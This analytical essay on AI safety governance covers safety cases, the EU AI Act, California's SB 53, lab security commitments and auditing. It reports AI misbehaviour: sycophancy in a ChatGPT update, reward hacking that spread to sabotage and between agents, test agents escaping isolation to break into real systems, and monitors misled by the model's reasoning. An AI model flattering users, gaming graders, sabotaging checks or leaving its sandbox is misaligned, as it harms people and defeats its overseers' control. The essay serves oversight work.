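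Labs publish the evidence in a model report, often called a system card, with a major release. Most of it resembles a Type 1 audit because it describes the model and its safeguards at about the time of release. A Type 2 version would give the filters' failure rate over the following six months, based on a sample drawn by someone outside the lab.

A safety case connects test results in an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Before production starts, a regulator has to accept the operator's argument that the platform is safe enough. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a lab might make about AI. A lab could argue that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that the safeguards would stop it, or that the model wouldn't cause one even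 if it could. Labs have relied on the first argument, which gets harder to make with each generation of models. OpenAI, for example, could not rule out its Critical level for Astra.

The third is an argument about alignment, and Anthropic's current policy comes close to recommending one. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026), the policy recommends that the whole industry provide a strong argument that models with some capacity for independent action and subterfuge won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. Singhal thinks frameworks like this one deliver security rather than safety.

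An oil company has to persuade a regulator, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has to persuade only itself: "They decide what is a good argument." He adds that a company can always persuade itself if it cares enough about the outcome. The objection seems right for any safety case that nobody outside the company can reject, however good the intentions behind it.

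### What the law requires and what companies have promised

The EU's AI Act imposes the widest duties, which apply to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack. The duties began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can show compliance by following a July 2025 code of practice, which requires a written framework and a report on each model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

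California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The framework must also cover risks from a lab's internal use of its models, though the lab may redact trade secrets and security details, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. Any developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a system card can serve as this report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public disclosures with the EU's, where similar information goes to regulators.

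SB 53 doesn't require audits. An earlier draft would have required them from 2030, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement before passing the bill. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

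California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law therefore didn't apply when OpenAI's models got out of a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, since nobody was hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed the bill, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

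The US government has relied on voluntary commitments by companies. In 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems' security before release, partly with independent experts (AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* reproduces the text). On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a new accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Banks organize their audits in a similar way.

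On December 3, the White House announced the accord's first deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It is also to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

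The auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and each company will then have its own standards. In a SOC 2 audit, by contrast, the accountants' professional body sets the criteria, so a company can't pass by choosing easy ones.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law, with enforcement since August 2026 | Law since January 2026 | Voluntary, with first deadlines on December 31 |
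| Outside check | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | None, though companies must disclose any they use | An auditor whom the company hires |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

### Who counts as an insider

It can be hard to tell whether a company has kept a rule it wrote for itself, as one public dispute shows. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking its security policy. He started from Anthropic's own list of attackers. For models that needed ASL-3 security, the policy promised strong protection against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams."

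Anthropic's models run in data centers belonging to Amazon and Google, and Microsoft had just joined them. Habryka reasoned that if a senior executive at one of those companies ordered a theft, its staff could get to the machines and alter the access logs. It is very hard to stop a skilled team from reading the memory of a computer it can physically open. So Anthropic wasn't protected against some of the attackers on its list. Habryka thought the policy promised more than any company in Anthropic's position could deliver, though he didn't consider the lack of protection reckless.

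The policy had an exception for "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic had widened the exception in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights", but it did not define "insider".

Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protection in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, he pointed to the May change in a later message. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy, said the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" roughly as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, does, to mean anyone with authorized access, whoever employs them. People with legitimate access are hard to defend against for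 much the same reasons whether they work for Anthropic or Amazon. Karnofsky also appealed to the rule's purpose, saying that at that level of capability he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that he doubted Amazon or Google would steal from a business partner.

Habryka thought an insider meant an employee of Anthropic, or at most a contractor. The policy listed "internal employees" among possible attackers and dealt with partners separately. He had thought the exception covered 50 to 100 people, and estimated that Karnofsky's reading would raise that to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. Habryka also argued that, under Karnofsky's reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival's chief executive with a request not to use them, and still comply with its policy.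 He was about 75% confident that a neutral judge would prefer his own reading. He estimated about a 6% chance that, within a year, one of the three companies would think an attempt to steal the weights was worth the risk.

Karnofsky then conceded that he had taken sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he didn't know why the policy said "systems that process model weights". On his narrower reading, a technician who can open the machine but has no permission to read the weights is not a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic had promised protection against that person after all. The argument then shifted to whether the technician could get the weights.

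Karnofsky guessed that it would be quite difficult. Another participant pointed to Amazon's Nitro system, which is designed to keep every Amazon employee from accessing customers' data. An outside security firm had reviewed the system. Habryka answered that attackers with physical access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on what secure data centers would need, much of which was not yet standard.

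Habryka's reading seems closer to the rule's text, and Karnofsky's to its purpose. Neither could show the other decisive evidence on the technical question, because the evidence was confidential. An auditor could have settled that question by testing a sample of machines and publishing only an opinion. But the auditor would first have needed to know who was in scope, which only Anthropic could say. In a contract dispute, a court would interpret the unclear term, often against the party that drafted it. Here, Anthropic itself wrote the rule, changed it shortly before it took effect, and decided afterwards what it had meant.

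Habryka could make his case only because Anthropic had published a list of attackers. He could not have made it against a lab that promised only "appropriate security", which gives labs a bad incentive to be vague. During the argument, Karnofsky said he was coming to think so much specific detail was unwise, and in 2026 the third version of Anthropic's policy moved away from hard commitments. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, even Habryka called the earlier version "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it.

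SB 53 may strengthen the incentive, because a large developer that violates its own framework now risks a fine. California's attorney general could therefore take up the next dispute of this kind. But the law doesn't set a minimum standard of security, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

### When paperwork stands in for protection

Ari Waldman, a law professor, interviewed privacy officers, lawyers and engineers at technology companies for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and later for *Industry Unbound* (2021). He found that companies had plenty of policies, training sessions and impact assessments, but that these often changed little about what the engineers built. In his account, privacy law tends to set vague requirements, such as reasonable protection. Compliance staff produce documents to meet these requirements, and regulators accept the documents as proof. Waldman took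 this account from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had observed the same pattern in American civil rights law, where judges came to treat an employer's grievance procedure as evidence that the employer didn't discriminate.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more positive conclusion a few years earlier. The leading chief privacy officers they interviewed had real influence and cared about what users expected as well as what the law required. Waldman looked for that influence among engineers and found little. Both studies may be accurate, since the people interviewed held different roles. An auditor at a frontier lab could follow Waldman's approach and ask the people who choose training rewards, rather than those who wrote the safety framework, when the framework last changed their plans.

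Facebook's history offers evidence for both sides. Under a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy program every two years. PwC's report for 2015 to 2017 found that the controls were working. During those two years, Facebook learned that a researcher had passed data on millions of its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The assessment therefore failed when it was most needed. But the settlement also put Facebook's commitments in writing, and in 2019 the FTC fined the company $5 billion for breaking them.

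Defenders of safety frameworks make a similar point, that a written commitment lets outsiders see a breach and gives them something to enforce. Habryka's post is one example. Another, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of releasing Claude Opus 4 without first defining the next security level, as an earlier version of its policy required. Anthropic's side answered that the current policy did specify the thresholds for that level. Readers could compare the two texts and decide for themselves, but they couldn't make Anthropic do anything. The $5 billion fine suggests that the power to enforce a commitment matters more than the quality of the document.

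### Whether borrowed terms kept their meaning

Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organizations took terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and redefined them until little of the original method remained. They call this "safety revisionism". They worry most about military use, where an inadequate safety case could get soldiers and civilians killed.

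The argument rests on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr separated two jobs. Engineers estimate how large a risk is, and society, through its elected representatives and regulators, decides how much risk it will accept. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit based on the ordinary risks people already live with:

$$10^{-4} \text{ deaths per person per year, or 100 a year per million people}$$

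An engineer who writes a safety case for a reactor has to show that the reactor meets a risk limit set by someone else. Frontier labs both estimate the risk from their own models and decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and West consider this undemocratic and unsafe.

The paper is right that a safety case needs a threshold set from outside. Legislators have supplied only part of one. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or do more than $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't state how unlikely such an event has to be. The paper's account of motives is less convincing. It accuses "AI safety" advocates of working to speed up military adoption, but many of the people who borrowed these terms want AI development to slow down.

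Starr's method needs failure rates, and a lab could reply that nobody has them for a model released last month. That is a fair reason not to give a number, but a poor reason to use the name of a method that depends on numbers. The older discipline is also less sound than this contrast suggests. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Established engineering firms had produced a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that writing it had become a box-ticking exercise because the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe. Using the term in its original sense wouldn't protect a lab whose staff assumed the same about their model.

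### What an auditor could sample

The White House timetable calls for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas", which seems to include checking whether a model has sound goals. But the stated purpose, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, is to keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. The new auditors can check that with access logs. The chatbot that flatters heart patients would pass because it doesn't break into any systems.

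The auditor could next test behavior by drawing 300 real conversations, with the patients' consent, in which a patient wanted to stop a medicine they needed, and having doctors read them. If the doctors found no bad advice, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the chatbot gave it in no more than about 1% of such conversations over the period. This would be a true Type 2 opinion, and a lab could buy one today, but it wouldn't be an opinion about goals. A model that puts the patient's health first and one that has only learned that doctors may be reading could give the same 300 answers, and drawing another 3,000 from the same source wouldn't show which model was which.

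Financial auditors face a similar problem because they can't test managers' honesty by sampling. Under auditing standards, they look instead at the conditions that lead to fraud, beginning with incentive and opportunity. A model's incentive is whatever training rewarded, and training leaves records of that. The auditor could take 200 pairs of medical answers that raters compared during training and ask doctors to judge them again. If the raters had preferred the worse advice in 40 of the 200, the lab would know that it had been rewarding flattery, even if the finished model had behaved well so far.

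The auditor could also test the monitoring team. With the lab managers' agreement, engineers would train a copy of the chatbot to flatter patients and give it to the team as a routine update. If the team approved the copy, the auditor could put very little trust in its earlier approvals of the real model. If the team caught the flattery, the auditor could put some trust in those approvals, at least for faults that engineers know how to plant.

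## Failures that have no attacker

Since April 2025, AI developers and outside researchers have documented several cases of models misbehaving without being attacked. Four of these accounts are detailed enough to work out what a threat model, a red team, a privacy guarantee and an audit would each have shown.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was too agreeable. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

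OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the update passed. Automated tests covered math, coding, chat and personality. Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with "direct harms performed by a malicious user", though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products. Finally, a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

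Nearly all the results were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. It chose to rely on the favorable numbers over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Those numbers were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the user trial then judged the model by the same kind of rating. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

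OpenAI discovered the problem only after releasing the update to the public. It monitored feedback for two days, changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most of the tests that could have stopped this launch were designed around a malicious user, but no such user caused the failure. A red team imitating one would have tried to extract forbidden answers and learned little about flattery. The expert testers, who weren't imitating anyone, came closest to catching the problem. A privacy guarantee would have preserved the preference for flattery because many people shared it.

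OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. An auditor could have caught the gap before launch by treating that rule as a control objective and asking which launch test enforced it, since none did. Checking only whether staff had followed the launch procedure would probably not have revealed the problem.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavior or personality problems block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the failure to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service goes down. The postmortem is another borrowed practice, and it worked well in this case because outsiders can see exactly which check was missing.

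### A model that learned to cheat, then to sabotage

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns reward hacking. The researchers took a model that had only been pre-trained and gave it information about how to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training runs, choosing ones that a program could pass without solving the problem. Separately, they tested it for deception, sabotage and willingness to help malicious people.

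The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, its misbehavior on the other tests rose sharply. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training, which used chat-style conversations, made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Preventing the cheating helped, and so did more varied safety training. A third, counterintuitive remedy was to tell the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. This almost completely removed the blatant misalignment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Anthropic already uses this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude. The model still learns to cheat, but apparently no longer associates cheating with other kinds of bad behavior.

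Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later experiment that is less open to the objection that researchers had coached the model, because it used faults that had turned up in practice. Researchers trained a model on 80 real environments, which are tasks packaged with an automatic grader. In each one, a model had cheated during an actual training run or reviewers had found that one could. In simulations, the resulting model tampered with its own reward, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and attacked other companies' systems. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

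Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. It found that a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Anthropic deliberately made the exploits easy, so the test measures whether a model will attack rather than how skilled it is, and the 38% doesn't predict how often such a model would attack a real company.

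A threat model that lists only outsiders would not cover this problem, because the flawed tasks came from inside the company. A red team that only chatted with the model after its safety training would probably have approved the model. Differential privacy would also help little, because the problem comes from a pattern that many tasks share.

An audit of the training tasks would have been much more useful, and Anthropic eventually did something similar. In February 2026, it noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it discarded three days of training. In April, it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. If one in ten is faulty, an auditor who picks 25 at random will very likely draw at least one:

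$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%$$

The auditor would still have to recognize the fault. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected, rather than honestly failing the test or reporting it.

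In most of the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, often labeled accepted or rejected. Vaid counted 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, about 80% of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The results below come from several experiments with Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a note that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
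| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always as rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| An unlabeled cheat, and the same warning | 20% |

A red team that tested Luna alone would have reported the 7% and missed the much higher rates in teams. Even 7% is enough to start the spread. If 16 agents each have that chance of cheating independently, the chance that at least one does is

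$$1 - 0.93^{16} \approx 69\%$$

and the others can then read its code.

The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw the rejected code cheated anyway. Vaid thinks an accepted cheat both suggests to agents that cheating is allowed and shows them how to do it. Agents copied the same cheat more often when the record marked it accepted, which supports the first explanation. But when Vaid removed the labels from one record, the number of copiers fell only from 81 of 84 to 74, which supports the second.

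Coordinated disclosure offers a possible remedy because it keeps a flaw private until there is a fix. A record that displays rejected cheats gives every agent the details at once. Vaid proposes testing whether removing those details would stop the spread, and recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Early warnings also help. In networks of 256 agents with unlabeled code, 30% were cheating after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings.

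This is also the one case that differential privacy describes well, because one agent's work changed what the others did. A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's rate of cheating from 9% to 86%, so

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{0.86}{0.09} \approx 2.3$$

If a system could hold $\varepsilon$ to 0.5, one cheat could raise the rate to about 15% at most. But the same limit would keep agents from learning much from a teammate's good solution, and that learning is the reason to have a shared record.

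The results may not apply to every model or kind of work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Within one conversation, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% after seeing an empty record. The gap shrank to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

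### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in environments meant to be cut off from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents got past the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its models on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

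The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm had left the connection open. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything. A later search found a fourth incident, from January. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

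Anthropic first treated its incidents mainly as a containment problem, "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". If that is right, the remedy is to isolate the test environment, check the isolation before each test, and automatically stop any run that unexpectedly reaches the internet. Both companies have strengthened their isolation and monitoring, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its incidents.

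In one test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Failed isolation doesn't explain these actions, because the connection was supposed to be open. Customers also want agents that can use the internet, so labs can't keep their models isolated forever.

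The incidents can also be read as bad choices by the models. Anthropic moved toward this view after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In Anthropic's most serious incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning and recklessness. It also regrets relying on Claude's statements about its beliefs to make strong claims about what Claude believed.

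OpenAI found similar patterns, including reward hacking and a refusal to give up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents also influenced one another, much as Vaid's did. One hesitated to act against an outside company but went ahead when another agent told it to. Some agents refused to take part. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

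If the models chose badly, the remedy is to remove training tasks that reward cheating and add impossible tasks that reward stopping. Anthropic had early versions of these impossible tasks when it trained Mythos 5, and it made one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with ChatGPT when it gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts.

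The third reading is a compliance breach, though it isn't obvious which rule anyone broke. Anthropic stated in its prompts that there was no internet access but never specified which systems were off limits. It now tells testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

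Staff also made mistakes. An OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand the significance. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but hadn't run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. On this reading, each test needs clear limits and someone with clear authority to stop it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

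A lab can apply all these remedies, but none replaces the others. Training seems to have helped in Anthropic's simulated version of the worst incident, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their real-world rate may be lower. But 30% is far too high for a lab to rely on training alone.

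Privacy guarantees don't address break-ins, but a red team could have found Anthropic's open connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to escape under close supervision before they begin a test. OpenAI had tested its isolation but missed the flaws that its agents used. Anthropic also admits that a test containing only fictional targets can look low-risk, which suggests that it had not counted the agent itself as a danger in its threat model.

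### Security methods used to look for misalignment

Labs have also used security methods to search for misalignment directly. In March 2025, Anthropic published the results of an exercise in which one group of researchers trained a model with a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from the automated raters used in training, even by exploiting their mistakes. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

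This was close to traditional red teaming, because someone had hidden a flaw for others to find. It shows that skilled auditors can discover a model's objective, at least when they know there is something to look for. It also suggests that outside testers who can only chat with a model may miss such an objective.

Labs have since made alignment assessments a regular part of their model reports. In its assessments, Anthropic tests a model in many simulated situations and scores its misbehavior. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. The assessments had already found milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in Claude models, including one that persuaded itself to fix prices in a business simulation. But Anthropic didn't learn from them how severe these problems could become. Its tests had never included a hacking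 exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said the model showed no new concerning alignment properties. It also noted that Anthropic had assessed Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, as posing very low alignment risk. The card is dated July 24, the day Anthropic identified the three incidents in its transcripts. In its later report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low.

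The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) had questioned these assessments in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. It thought the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough, because a model may notice it is being tested. Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have known then that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into real outside systems in January. Anthropic found that incident in August, among transcripts its first search had missed.

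Anthropic has also adapted threat models and safety cases to misalignment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) noted that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had so far come into force mainly to address human misuse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) opens its main analysis with a threat model for misalignment in high-stakes settings. It then argues in numbered claims that a catastrophe is unlikely, and lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models detecting tests more often than Anthropic believes.

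Outsiders have had limited ability to check these arguments. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's newer agreement with METR gives investigators much wider access to transcripts and staff.

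The best evidence for security methods comes from filters that Anthropic had built to stop human hackers. The filters detect signs of an attack regardless of who is responsible, and Anthropic found that they would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth if they had been switched on. But they also block so much legitimate hacking practice that labs can't use them when testing how well a model hacks. A monitor intended mainly to catch sabotage by the model did worse than the filters. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning described the environment as simulated. When researchers hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50%.

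Researchers are still looking for better tests of why a model behaves well. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) reports that models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud in realistic scenarios. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) addresses models that give the right output for the wrong reason, like a game-playing agent that seemed to seek a coin but had only learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. A test for this could help auditors tell a model that cares about a patient from one that has learned what doctors approve of.

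The table below shows what each practice would probably have revealed in the four cases.

| Case | Threat model | Red team | Privacy guarantee | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattering update | Nothing, if it listed only malicious users | Little from simulated attackers; expert testers sensed a problem | Nothing | A rule against sycophancy with no launch test to enforce it |
| Cheating that led to sabotage | Little, if it listed only outsiders | Little in chat, more in agent tasks | Nothing | Flawed training tasks, if reviewers recognized them |
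| Cheating that spread between agents | The risk of trusting teammates' work | A low rate for one agent, a high rate for teams | A measure of one agent's influence on others | Nearly every cheat, though rejection didn't stop the copying |
| Agents that reached real systems | The danger, if the lab treated its own model as an untrusted insider | Anthropic's open connection, but perhaps not OpenAI's unknown flaws | Nothing | Unmonitored tests, unclear limits and warnings that staff failed to escalate |

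## Does a security framing hide misalignment?

In the four cases above, most security practices would have revealed little unless someone had already thought of the model itself as a danger. Some critics make the broader complaint that borrowing from security changed which dangers the labs look for, so that failures without an attacker go unnoticed for longer than they should.

### The charge and its premises

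Several writers have made parts of this complaint. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Security practice needs an adversary to plan against and a boundary for the adversary to cross.
2. A lab that staffs and measures its safety work as security will put its effort where it can name an adversary.
3. Some serious misalignment has no adversary and crosses no boundary that anyone drew.
4. Therefore that misalignment gets too little attention.

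The claim that security needs an adversary and a boundary is nearly true by definition, but a lab can define both more broadly than security engineers usually do. It can treat its own model as the adversary, as Google DeepMind does in its classification of risks. It can also treat a rule against flattery as a boundary and count each flattering reply as a breach. OpenAI had such a rule when it released the flattering version of ChatGPT, but no launch test enforced it.

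The argument depends most on the claim that labs with a security framing neglect problems that have no adversary. Milton Leal, who tests chatbots with automated attacks, says in *Security methods, safety goals* (2025) that they tend to. Leal writes that work labeled "security-only" usually goes to the security department, which tries to prevent breaches, so biased treatment, deceptive persuasion and misaligned agents may get less attention. This is a practitioner's impression, and Leal gives no figures for it.

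In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) suggest how a security framing might hide misalignment. They point out that the boundaries of a research field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult. Their own example is research on bias and privacy, which many people in AI safety treat as marginal even though it also aims to prevent harm from AI.

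Figures on how frontier labs divide their safety staff, tests and model-report pages between misuse and misalignment would be better evidence than individual documents, but no lab seems to publish them. Some documents support the charge that a security framing hides misalignment. In April 2025, OpenAI's launch-blocking tests dealt mostly with malicious users. That month's version of its Preparedness Framework treated a model's tendency to undermine its own safeguards as a "research category", which OpenAI would study without setting thresholds like those it had for biological weapons and cyberattacks. But Anthropic's August 2026 risk report opens its main analysis with misalignment, so the charge may have been truer in early 2025 than it is now.

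A 2025 experiment that Singhal cites gives stronger evidence that serious misalignment can arise without an attacker and outside the boundaries a lab has drawn. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on a narrow set of insecure computer code. The model then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and said that AI should enslave humans. Nobody had attacked it, and a lab that had drawn its boundaries around biology and hacking would have had no reason to check a model trained on programming exercises for such views.

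Other misalignment looks much more like an attack. A model that sabotages its overseers' code behaves enough like a dishonest employee that security engineers know how to start defending against it. If a security framing hides misalignment that doesn't look like an attack, we would expect labs to pay more attention to sabotage than to flattery, although both are misalignment. The passages Singhal quotes from the labs' frameworks fit this prediction. They concern models that undermine safeguards, interfere with their operators or keep themselves running, and none concerns a model that agrees too readily.

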